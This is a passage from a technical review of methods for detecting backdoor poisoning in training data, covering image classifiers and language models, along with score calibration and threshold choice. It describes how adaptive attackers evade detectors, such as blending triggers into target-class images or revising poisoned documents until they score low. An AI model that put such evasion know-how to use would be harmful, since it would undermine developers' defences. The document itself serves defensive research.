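A picture with c₀ = 0.9 and c* = 0.1 scores 0.9. One with c₀ = 0.1 and c* = 0.98 scores about 0.02, and AGPD removes it because its score is below the threshold of 0.05. The furthest picture always scores 0, so every round removes at least one picture, whether or not it is poisoned. AGPD repeats the process until the class is empty, then goes back to a round at which the distribution of scores had settled, so the final decision depends on both the threshold and this stopping rule.

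The main tests used a poison rate of 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks. The triggers included patches, faint overlaid images, warping, and patterns that varied by image. AGPD had an average recall of 96.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.17% on CIFAR-10, and 99.92% and 0.14% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, recall was still around 90% for most attacks. With a different network, recall on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same, but the false-positive rate rose to 1.87%.

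Yuan and colleagues also retrained models on the filtered CIFAR-10 data. For a simple patch trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 93.79% to 1.41%. The highest remaining success rate among the nine attacks they tested this way was 9.67%.

AGPD's class test is a weak point. In one experiment, an attacker who knew the method blended the trigger into pictures that already belonged to the target class. The backdoor worked 88% of the time, but the class scored only 3.42, so AGPD passed the whole class and found none of the poison. When the researchers used 200 distant pictures instead of the single furthest one, the class scored 8.50 and recall rose to 99.96%. A developer who sees only the label "clean" doesn't see the 3.42, which might have justified a closer look.

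### The course of an example's loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), an earlier method, assumes that a model's loss on poisoned examples falls unusually fast at the start of training. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, ABL found 90.80% of the poisoned examples in one attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.17% in another.

Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest why a simple rule based on loss is unreliable. Poisoned pictures with the white square had lower losses than clean ones. Poisoned losses were often higher when the trigger worked only on pictures from one source class, and always higher with Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

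Their method, Telltale, uses the whole curve instead. It trains a model on the suspect data and records the loss of every example at every epoch. Once the loss on separate validation data levels off, training continues for a set number of epochs, and Telltale discards the earlier part of each curve. A small neural network then compresses the rest into a shorter series z_i of length m. Next, a Fourier transform expresses the series as a sum of waves:

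F_i(k) = Σ_t z_i(t) e^(−2πi·kt/m),

where the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit and k is the frequency. Telltale keeps the amplitude and phase at each frequency.

The binary label comes from DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers. A point needs four points within a radius of 5 to form the core of a cluster. DBSCAN can return a single cluster for a clean dataset. K-means with two clusters has to divide even clean data, and when Gao and colleagues tried it, it flagged 50.97% of the clean examples.

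Telltale was tested on images, audio, text and a regression task, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The reported "detection accuracy" is recall.

| Test | Poison rate | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, warped pictures | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 95.52% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger for one source class | 2% | 97.55% | 0.45% |
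| CIFAR-10, attack built to evade detectors | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0% | not applicable | 1.24% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Short questions | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Estimating age from faces | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

These results are strong, but they don't support the paper's main claim of at least 95.52% detection accuracy and at most 0.61% false positives in all evaluations. Recall was slightly below 95.52% in three of the tests, and the false-positive rate was two to three times the claimed maximum in two of them.

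Narcissus poisoned 25 of the 50,000 pictures. At the reported rates, Telltale would find about 24 of them and also flag about 305 clean pictures, so its precision would be about 7%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it would flag about 620 pictures.

In two attacks that Gao and colleagues examined, the model misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged. Removing such pictures may discard mislabelled examples, but also difficult ones that the model could have learned from. The model did not assign about 60% of the poisoned pictures that Telltale missed to the attacker's class, so those pictures may have contributed little to the backdoor. It classified the rest as the attacker wanted.

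Telltale also depends heavily on how it prepares the curves. Without the compression step, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 35.30%, and without the Fourier transform it rose to 40.10%. Because a Fourier transform alone leaves the relative distances between series unchanged, the transform's benefit must come from using amplitude and phase, or from a cluster radius that happens to suit the transformed numbers.

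### What a cluster leaves out

DBSCAN assigns examples to groups but doesn't measure how close an example came to another group. If Telltale flags 300 examples and the developer has time to check only 50, the developer can't use the cluster labels to decide which to check first. To flag fewer examples, the developer has to change the cluster settings and rerun the algorithm, which may also regroup the data.

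SCAn, a detector that looks for two groups of representations within a class, labels each example as either poisoned or clean. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare precision at different levels of recall, which they couldn't do with one fixed set of labels. They therefore scored each example based on its distance to the hyperplane, the flat boundary that separates the two groups.

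Suppose five examples have signed distances of 6, 5, 0.4, −0.2 and −7, with positive values on the poisoned side. The first three all get the same "poisoned" cluster label. Using the distances, a cautious developer could check the example at −0.2 as well as those three, and a developer who could check only two would choose those at 6 and 5. The labels record only which side of zero each distance falls on, so the distances can't be recovered from them.

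Adding distances doesn't make a poor detector accurate. On CIFAR-10 with 20 or 50 poisoned pictures, SCAn still had very low precision. It began to work well only when Lin and colleagues gave it more poisoned pictures to analyse, 300 in the 20-picture case and 104 in the 50-picture case.

SCAn also has a class-level test like AGPD's, which can hide a good ranking. On ImageNet, a large picture collection, this test failed to identify the poisoned class. But when the researchers ranked the websites that supplied the pictures by how many SCAn had flagged from each, without using the class-level result, they got perfect precision and recall.

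Lin and colleagues' own method, AME, scores a training example by its average effect on a particular wrong prediction:

AME_n = E[U(S ∪ {n}) − U(S)].

S is a random subset of the training data without example n, and U(S) is the probability that a model trained on S gives to the wrong answer. The method estimates the effects of all the examples together by training many models on different subsets. It sets the threshold using dummy variables that have no effect on training, whose scores indicate how high a score can be by chance.

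With 50 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, AME reached a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 54.4%. AME needs a wrong prediction to explain, so it suits investigating an attack afterward better than filtering data before training. It also takes a lot of computation. The researchers' formula implies training roughly 2,600 models for a test on about a million Amazon reviews from 1,000 sources. In that test, AME detected the 11 poisoned sources with a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 97.3%.

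### From image classifiers to language models

Some of these detectors have worked on text, but only with small classifiers. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on film reviews with a misspelled word as the trigger, and on short questions with "Do" added at the front. In both cases, the model chose from a few labels. A large language model predicts the next token instead, and a web page has no single class label. Spectral signatures, AGPD and SCAn compare examples within a class, so a developer would first need another way to group documents.

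Loss curves are also harder to obtain in language model pretraining, where a model may see a document only once or a few times. Telltale trained its models for 30 to 400 epochs and used only the last part of each curve. Most of these detectors also require a developer to train a model on the suspect data and then train again after filtering. This is practical for CIFAR-10, but it could almost double the compute needed for a large pretraining run unless the developer can find the same poison with a smaller model.

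Poison in pretraining data can also be far rarer than in any of these tests. The lowest poison rate in Telltale's tests was 0.05% of examples, about 300 times the share of training tokens that Souly and colleagues poisoned for their largest model. Scoring examples individually also cannot detect poison that leaves no trace in any single example.

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is a more promising setting. *GradSentry* (2026) detects backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of large language models. It computes the gradient of each example as a matrix and examines the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. Spectral entropy is usually calculated by dividing each singular value by their total, which gives shares p_j, and then taking

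H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j.

If one direction dominates, H is close to 0, and if k directions are equally strong, H is log k. In *GradSentry*'s experiments, poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones. The method sets a threshold from the distribution of entropies in the dataset and removes the examples above it. It doesn't require classes or pairwise comparisons of examples, so it suits language models better than most of the image detectors do.

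The paper reports that the method works across datasets, attack types and poison rates, including when there is little data. But its experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and calculating a separate gradient for every example can take a lot of memory. High entropy is also only indirect evidence of poisoning, since a clean example that teaches several things at once might have it too.

If the training data is no longer available, a developer can only test the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four methods for bringing out a hidden backdoor when the tester has the model's weights but not its training data or a clean version of the model. Such a test can give developers reason to distrust a model, but it can't identify which training examples to remove.

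## When a score can be read as a probability

A score can put examples in the right order and still be wrong as a probability. Suppose a detector gives three groups of documents scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but the shares that are actually poisoned are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The order is right, but every score is far too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, so a good AUC is no evidence of calibration.

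Judges that rank answers about equally well can accept very different shares of them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 setups of language-model judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. All 33 ranked answers better than chance. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% and a fine-tuned model about 90%, yet each ordered pairs of answers as the workers did about 60% of the time.

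Some filtering decisions depend only on how examples are ranked. A developer who keeps the best 10% of pages, or divides the ranked pages into twenty quality tiers, gets the same result whether the top page scores 0.99 or 0.6. Removing a fixed quota of the most suspicious examples also requires only a ranking, although the size of the quota depends on an assumed poison rate. Other decisions require scores that are accurate as probabilities. If keeping a poisoned example does 100 times as much harm as losing a clean one, the developer should drop every example whose probability of being poisoned is above about 1%, and a detector that inflates its scores will drop far too many. Weighting each example by its probability of being clean also requires accurate probabilities.

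### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the examples into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of examples there that are in fact bad. It then averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |bad_b − score_b|.

Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b and N is the total. Suppose one bin has 800 examples with an average score of 0.1, and 5% of them are bad. The other has 200 examples with an average score of 0.8, and 60% of them are bad. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. When the score is a model's confidence in its own answers, the share of correct answers replaces the share of bad examples.

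ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. As Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*, a model that reports the base rate for every example is calibrated. In the dataset of one million examples with 1,000 poisoned, a detector can have a low ECE without identifying any poisoned examples. One that gives every example a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero, and one that gives every example a score of 0 has an ECE of 0.001.

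Many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for bad, 0 for good). Its expected value is lowest when the scorer reports the true probability, and it rewards both calibration and separating good examples from bad ones. It has a similar weakness when poison is rare, since a detector that always outputs 0 gets a Brier score of 0.001 if one example in 1,000 is poisoned.

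### Three ways to recalibrate a score

A developer can convert a classifier's scores into probabilities without retraining it. The three common methods all fit a conversion rule on labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of the score, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. The developer picks the T that gives the labelled examples the lowest log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. Any T leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but T = 2 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75, because its odds fall from 9 to √9 = 3.

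Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant b. Because b can shift every score in the same direction, Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, can correct a detector whose scores are consistently too high.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an example being bad never falls as its score rises. It sorts the labelled examples by score and starts with each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher share of bad examples than the next group up, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the shares never fall. If the labels in score order are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, with 1 meaning bad, the second and third examples merge and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With so few labels, these are crude estimates of probability, and merging loses some of the ranking because it creates ties.

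*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, the simplest method it compared, was often the most effective. But an adjustment fitted on one kind of data may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models judge whether answers were correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. They fitted each adjustment in one domain and tested it in another, which gave 448 transfers. The table compares the results with the unadjusted scores, which had an average Brier score of 0.414.

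| Method | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from another domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

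Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer. Still, 16 labels from the target domain did better than 24 from another domain. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either labels from it or assumptions about it. A developer who has calibrated a quality classifier on web pages should probably label some code before using the classifier's probabilities on code.

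Recalibration also adds no evidence. When Lyu and Thompson applied isotonic regression to their judges, the average error almost vanished, but the best judge's scores still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. The calibration target mattered too. When they calibrated the scores to predict a worker's average rating and counted those at or above the acceptance mark of 7, the median judge's share was off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of a rating of at least 7 reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. By the same logic, a classifier that correctly predicts a page's average grade doesn't give the probability that the page deserves at least a 3.

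### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, because it would see too little poison otherwise. Its scores then assume a base rate of 50%. In odds, the correction to a new base rate π from a training share π₀ is

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

For balanced training data, π₀ / (1 − π₀) is 1, so the old odds equal the likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector trained on such data gives a document a score of 0.9, or odds of 9. At a base rate of 0.1%, the new odds are 9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.009. The probability of poisoning is then about 0.9%, so the document is almost certainly clean, even though it is about nine times as likely to be poisoned as a random one.

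This correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −6.9. It moves every score by the same amount in log-odds, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that any error in the log-odds keeps its size. The same error can become much larger in probabilities. At a base rate of 0.1%, balanced scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 become 50% and 91%, so a detector for rare poisoned examples has to be accurate in the third and fourth decimal places.

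The same method works for a flag as for a score. The detector in the running example flags 90% of poisoned examples and 1% of clean ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. The odds that an example is poisoned are 1 to 999 before the flag and 90 to 999 after it. The odds after the flag correspond to a probability of 8.3%, which is the detector's precision.

That 8.3% is an average over everything above the threshold. If the threshold were a balanced score of 0.9, a document just above it would have about a 0.9% probability of being poisoned, and the highest-scoring documents would have a much higher one. A developer who treats all 10,890 flagged examples as 8% likely to be poisoned overestimates the probability for most of them.

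On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall when attacks are rare, but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that intrusion detectors need extremely low false-alarm rates, and finds that newer machine-learning detectors are only slightly better than older ones.

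### Why poisoning scores are harder to calibrate

A developer can calibrate a quality score by having a judge grade a few thousand random pages, which will include plenty of good and bad ones. But a random sample of 10,000 documents from the running example would contain about ten poisoned ones, too few to fit a reliable calibration curve for a poison score. At the poison rate Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, the sample would probably contain none.

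The base rate is also unknown, and estimating it from the detector's flags is fragile. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's reported share for its error rates, which they measure on examples that humans have labelled. Applied to a detector, the standard correction is

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

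In the running example this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true base rate. But if the developer had measured the false-positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.2%, twice the true rate. A measurement of 1.1% would give a negative estimate. Telling these false-positive rates apart reliably would take tens of thousands of documents known to be clean.

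Another method, by Saerens and colleagues, estimates the base rate from the scores themselves. It starts with a guess, corrects every score for that base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that this works well if the scores are calibrated first. A developer searching for poison lacks that calibration. The method also assumes that only the shares of the classes have changed, and that the examples within each class look the same as before. It helped when Afrin and Shihab created a change of that kind, but on their real changes of domain it was the only method that made scores worse on average.

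An attacker can deliberately break that assumption. A developer can plant artificial poison and calibrate on it, but the resulting probabilities may not hold for other attacks. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, one detector caught most of the poison in one attack and almost none in another, so how strongly a flag indicates poison depends on the attack. An attacker with access to the detector could also revise a poisoned document until it scores only 0.1.

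Researchers have studied attacks on confidence scores mostly in image classifiers that are already trained. In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), small changes to the input images often raised ECE more than tenfold, and existing attack detectors were less reliable at catching them. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that defences that protect a classifier's predicted labels don't sufficiently protect its confidence. An attacker can therefore ruin a policy based on a detector's probabilities without changing its yes/no decisions.

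### Scores from language-model judges

Language models supply many of the grades behind quality filters, and the numbers they give are often poorly calibrated. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs and state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B-A22B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o had an ECE of 39.3 points and was right about half the time.

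Newer models still have the problem, though the tasks differ too much to measure the improvement. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A single correction fitted on a mixture of easy and hard pages could therefore be wrong for both.

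Models' stated confidence also clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 8 to 17 points.

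Grades for documents also cluster on a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale that allowed half points. In *UniGeM* (2026), a model rated code for use as training data on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave over 60% of the samples a 5 for code quality. A developer could not use those ratings to select the best 30% of samples, because more than twice that many received the top grade.

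The range of the scale also changes the result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judge, the answers and the criteria fixed, changed only the range, and converted all scores to a 0-to-100 scale. With a range of 6 to 7, 16% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did, probably because the judge tends to give round numbers. If it gives a perfect answer 7 when the maximum is 7.2, the converted score is 20 points too low. A developer who changes a grading prompt from a 0-to-5 scale to a 0-to-10 scale therefore can't assume that doubling the threshold will give the same results.

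If the judge's token probabilities are available, a developer can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a judge gives page A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and page B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely grade for both pages is 4, but their expected grades are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the expected grade for this reason.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) applied the idea to the digits of a stated confidence. On a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B had used only eight different confidence values and had given exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. The new method produced 630 different values. With it, a developer who wanted 98% accuracy on the sentences kept had to reject 28.1% of the set instead of 39.7%. But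 the average expected calibration error (ECE) over four datasets only fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The method gives a developer more thresholds to choose from, but it doesn't make the scores better probabilities.

### Disagreement among annotators

Human judgements can also supply graded labels. If 35 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 15 call it a dog, the picture can carry the soft label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog" instead of the majority's answer. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes collecting soft labels of this kind for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on these labels performed better on unfamiliar pictures and under adversarial attacks.

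Collecting several labels per picture adds little information for most pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated an uncertainty score for each picture from the same human labels, and over 80% scored below 0.1. A developer with a limited budget might therefore collect one label for every example and more only where the first annotator or a classifier is unsure. Small panels give rough estimates. If three of five people call a page harmful, the share is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.22.

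Later work has moved from pictures to text, and from predicting a group's labels to predicting those of individual annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the distribution of labels for each item or the label that a particular annotator would give. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict individual annotators' labels from examples, then combined the predictions into soft labels, with competitive results. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tested a method that works well in mathematics and coding, which is to generate several chains of reasoning and have a judge model choose the best. It reports that the method doesn't yet work for predicting disagreement, perhaps because there is no single correct answer for the judge to recognise.

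A single judge model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for a panel. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between the spread of a judge's probabilities over the possible grades and the spread of human grades.

A soft label of 0.7 for "harmful" means that 70% of the annotators called the page harmful. A developer may want this number for quality and harm, because people's judgements largely define both. For poisoning, the share of annotators who call a page poisoned doesn't indicate whether it is when they can't see what the attacker changed.

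## Choosing the threshold

To turn a score into a decision to keep or drop an example, a developer has to choose a threshold. Common ways to choose one are to compare the harm from keeping a bad example with the harm from dropping a clean one, limit the share of clean examples lost, fix the share of data to keep, or train models at several thresholds and see which model does best.

### Comparing costs

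Suppose that losing a clean example costs u and keeping a bad one costs h. If an example has probability p of being bad, the expected cost of dropping it is (1 − p)u and the expected cost of keeping it is ph. Dropping is cheaper when ph > (1 − p)u, which rearranges to

p > u / (u + h).

With u = 1 and h = 3, the threshold is 0.25, so the developer should drop many examples that are probably clean. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this kind of rule for classifiers in general. The threshold depends only on the ratio of u to h, so their units don't matter.

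Both costs need the same baseline. A developer who counts u as both a cost of dropping a clean example and a benefit of keeping one has counted the same gain twice, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.4. Costs can also differ between examples. Elkan considers credit card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. A page in a language with little text online may also be worth more than another English page. If losing it costs 3 instead of 1, the threshold for that page is 0.5.

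Graded scores make it easy to adjust the threshold if the relative harm of false positives and false negatives changes. A yes/no detector usually has a threshold of 0.5 built in, and moving it to 0.25 means retraining the detector with a third as many clean examples. Elkan argues that changing the proportion of clean examples this way has little effect on some standard learning methods. He recommends training on the data as it is and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

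If the ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong, a developer can add up the weighted errors at each threshold on labelled validation examples and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Course slides from SLDS LMU, a machine learning group in Munich, apply this method to loan applicants with the same 1-to-3 weighting of errors. For one classifier, the threshold with the lowest total was far from the theoretical one. A developer looking for poison usually can't use this method, because it requires known poisoned examples.

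The cost rule is applied to one example at a time, so it assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. This is reasonable for spam, since each extra page wastes about as much of the training budget as the last. But it can fail for poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor but 100 did not. One more poisoned document may do almost no harm or a lot, depending on how many others get through the filter, so no single value of h is right.

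The rule also ignores whether errors occur together. Suppose 300 documents each have a 0.2 probability of being poisoned. With a threshold of 0.25, the developer keeps them all, and the expected number of poisoned documents is 60 whether or not they were poisoned independently. If they were, the actual number is probably close to 60, which would be too few for the gibberish backdoor. But if they came from one source that poisoned either all of them or none, there is a 20% chance that all 300 are poisoned, which would be enough.

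For poisoning, it would make more sense to limit the number of poisoned documents that survive. If 100 are too few to do harm and the data contains 1,000, the detector needs a recall of 90%. If the data contains 5,000, it needs 98%. But the developer knows neither how many poisoned documents there are nor how many the attack needs.

### Limiting false positives

A developer who can't estimate base rates or the harm from each kind of error can instead choose what share of clean examples to lose. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, shows that flagging the examples with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest recall possible at that false-positive rate. Here an example's likelihood ratio is its probability among poisoned documents divided by its probability among clean ones.

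Suppose a detector can distinguish four kinds of document, with these invented frequencies:

| Kind | Share of clean documents | Share of poisoned documents | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
| B | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| C | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| All others | 98% | 0% | 0 |

With a false-positive budget of 1%, the best choice is to flag A and B, which gives a recall of 70%. C contains more poisoned examples than B, but flagging it produces more false positives per poisoned example caught. Flagging A and a random half of C would give a recall of only 65%.

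The cost rule uses the same ranking, but its cutoff depends on the base rate. If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, even a document of kind A is only about 9% likely to be poisoned, so costs of 1 and 3 would mean keeping everything. A developer who sets a 1% budget and flags A and B is acting as if keeping a poisoned document were about 25 to 33 times as bad as losing a clean one. Doing this calculation before settling on a budget is useful because a round number like 1% can imply a trade-off that the developer would reject.

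The lemma assumes that the developer knows how both clean and poisoned documents are distributed. Against an unknown attack there may be no single best test, since a test designed for one trigger can be poor at finding another. But the developer can still set the threshold for a given budget using only clean documents. With 10,000 clean documents and a 1% budget, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest suspicion score.

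Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a version of this procedure with a guarantee. It requires n clean reference documents that the detector didn't train on. If higher scores are more suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new document x is

p(x) = (1 + number of reference documents that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 reference documents score at least as high as x, the p-value of x is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. A new clean document from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less. Dropping every document with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average.

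This guarantee holds for any detector, however bad, because it limits only false positives. A detector that gave random scores would meet it but catch only about 1% of the poisoned documents. The p-value isn't the probability that a document is clean, because it doesn't account for the base rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, and a developer has just one. With 999 reference documents and a 1% budget, the actual false-positive rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. In the dataset of one million examples, that means about 3,000 more or fewer clean documents flagged. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, but the detector may then catch fewer bad documents.

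A developer can use the same p-values to control precision. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most qk/m, and flags the first k. On average, at most a share q of the flagged documents are clean. Bates and colleagues prove that this holds for conformal p-values, even though these p-values all depend on the same reference set. Flagging 1,000 documents out of a million with q = 10% would require a cutoff of 0.0001. With n clean reference documents, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so the developer would need at least 9,999 of them.

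Some tests become unreliable when their p-values are all computed from the same reference set. Fisher's test, for example, combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers, which could be useful for checking a dataset from an untrusted supplier. When the test is set to a false alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate is 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the reference set. An adjusted cutoff corrects this.

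The guarantee requires the reference examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*ConfHit*, 2026). If the reference set comes from Wikipedia and the training data from web forums, harmless forum posts may look suspicious, and the false-positive rate can go far above the budget. The same can happen if the detector was trained on the reference documents, because it may score them as more normal than new harmless documents. Some extensions allow for a change in the mix of documents, but they require an estimate of that change.

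Poisoned documents in the reference set cause a different problem by making high scores look normal. Suppose a reference set of 10,000 documents includes 200 poisoned ones that score higher than all the clean ones. With a 1% budget, the detector would then flag only about half of new poisoned documents with similar scores. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of the same size would be expected to contain only ten poisoned documents, which would do much less damage. The main risk is therefore an attacker who can choose what enters the reference set.

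### Keeping a fixed share

A quota such as the top 10% is simpler and guarantees how much data the developer will have. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, which ranks web pages by similarity to questions from benchmarks (standard tests of language models). By default, it keeps the top 10% of tokens. The researchers set the threshold for this share by scoring 100,000 held-back documents, which they found was enough to give stable thresholds.

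Setting a quota means assuming that the chosen share suits the data. The top 10% of a raw web crawl may include little spam, but keeping only the top 10% of a carefully cleaned collection excludes a great deal of good text. A quota may also leave too little text for training. A 10% quota on Nemotron-CC, a web collection that includes rewritten pages, leaves 630 billion tokens, which a production run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat about 24 times.

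Two filters with the same quota can also keep very different documents. In a comparison of two versions of BETR with DCLM's classifier, only 19% of the top-10% documents were common to all three. For poisoning, setting a quota also requires guessing the poison rate, as with spectral signatures.

### Comparing trained models

A developer can avoid these assumptions by training a model at each of several thresholds and keeping the threshold that gives the best model. Sweeps like this produced the thresholds of 3 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.5 for Ostapenko and colleagues' medical text. They don't require calibrated scores, but they take a lot of compute, so developers usually run them with smaller models or shorter training than the final run will use.

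Small differences in a sweep can be noise. For BETR, the researchers trained ten models on the same data with different random starting points and data orders. The models' average benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so a half-point gap between two single runs could easily be chance.

The result also depends on which benchmarks the developer uses. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on data that BETR had matched to ten common benchmarks scored 66.5 on them, while a model trained on unfiltered data scored 63.3. On 39 other benchmarks, both models scored 44.2. A developer who tested only on the first ten would overestimate how much the filter had improved the model.

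A sweep over thresholds may not show which one removes enough poison, because ordinary benchmarks don't contain the trigger. Planting artificial poison and testing for it would help only against similar attacks.

### How the best threshold changes with compute

Even a careful sweep can give the wrong answer for a larger model. The BETR researchers tested this on Nemotron-CC by keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. The strictest filter gave the best accuracy at small compute budgets, and looser filters overtook it as compute grew. The researchers fitted the best percentage to keep as

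F = 0.00004 × C^0.25,

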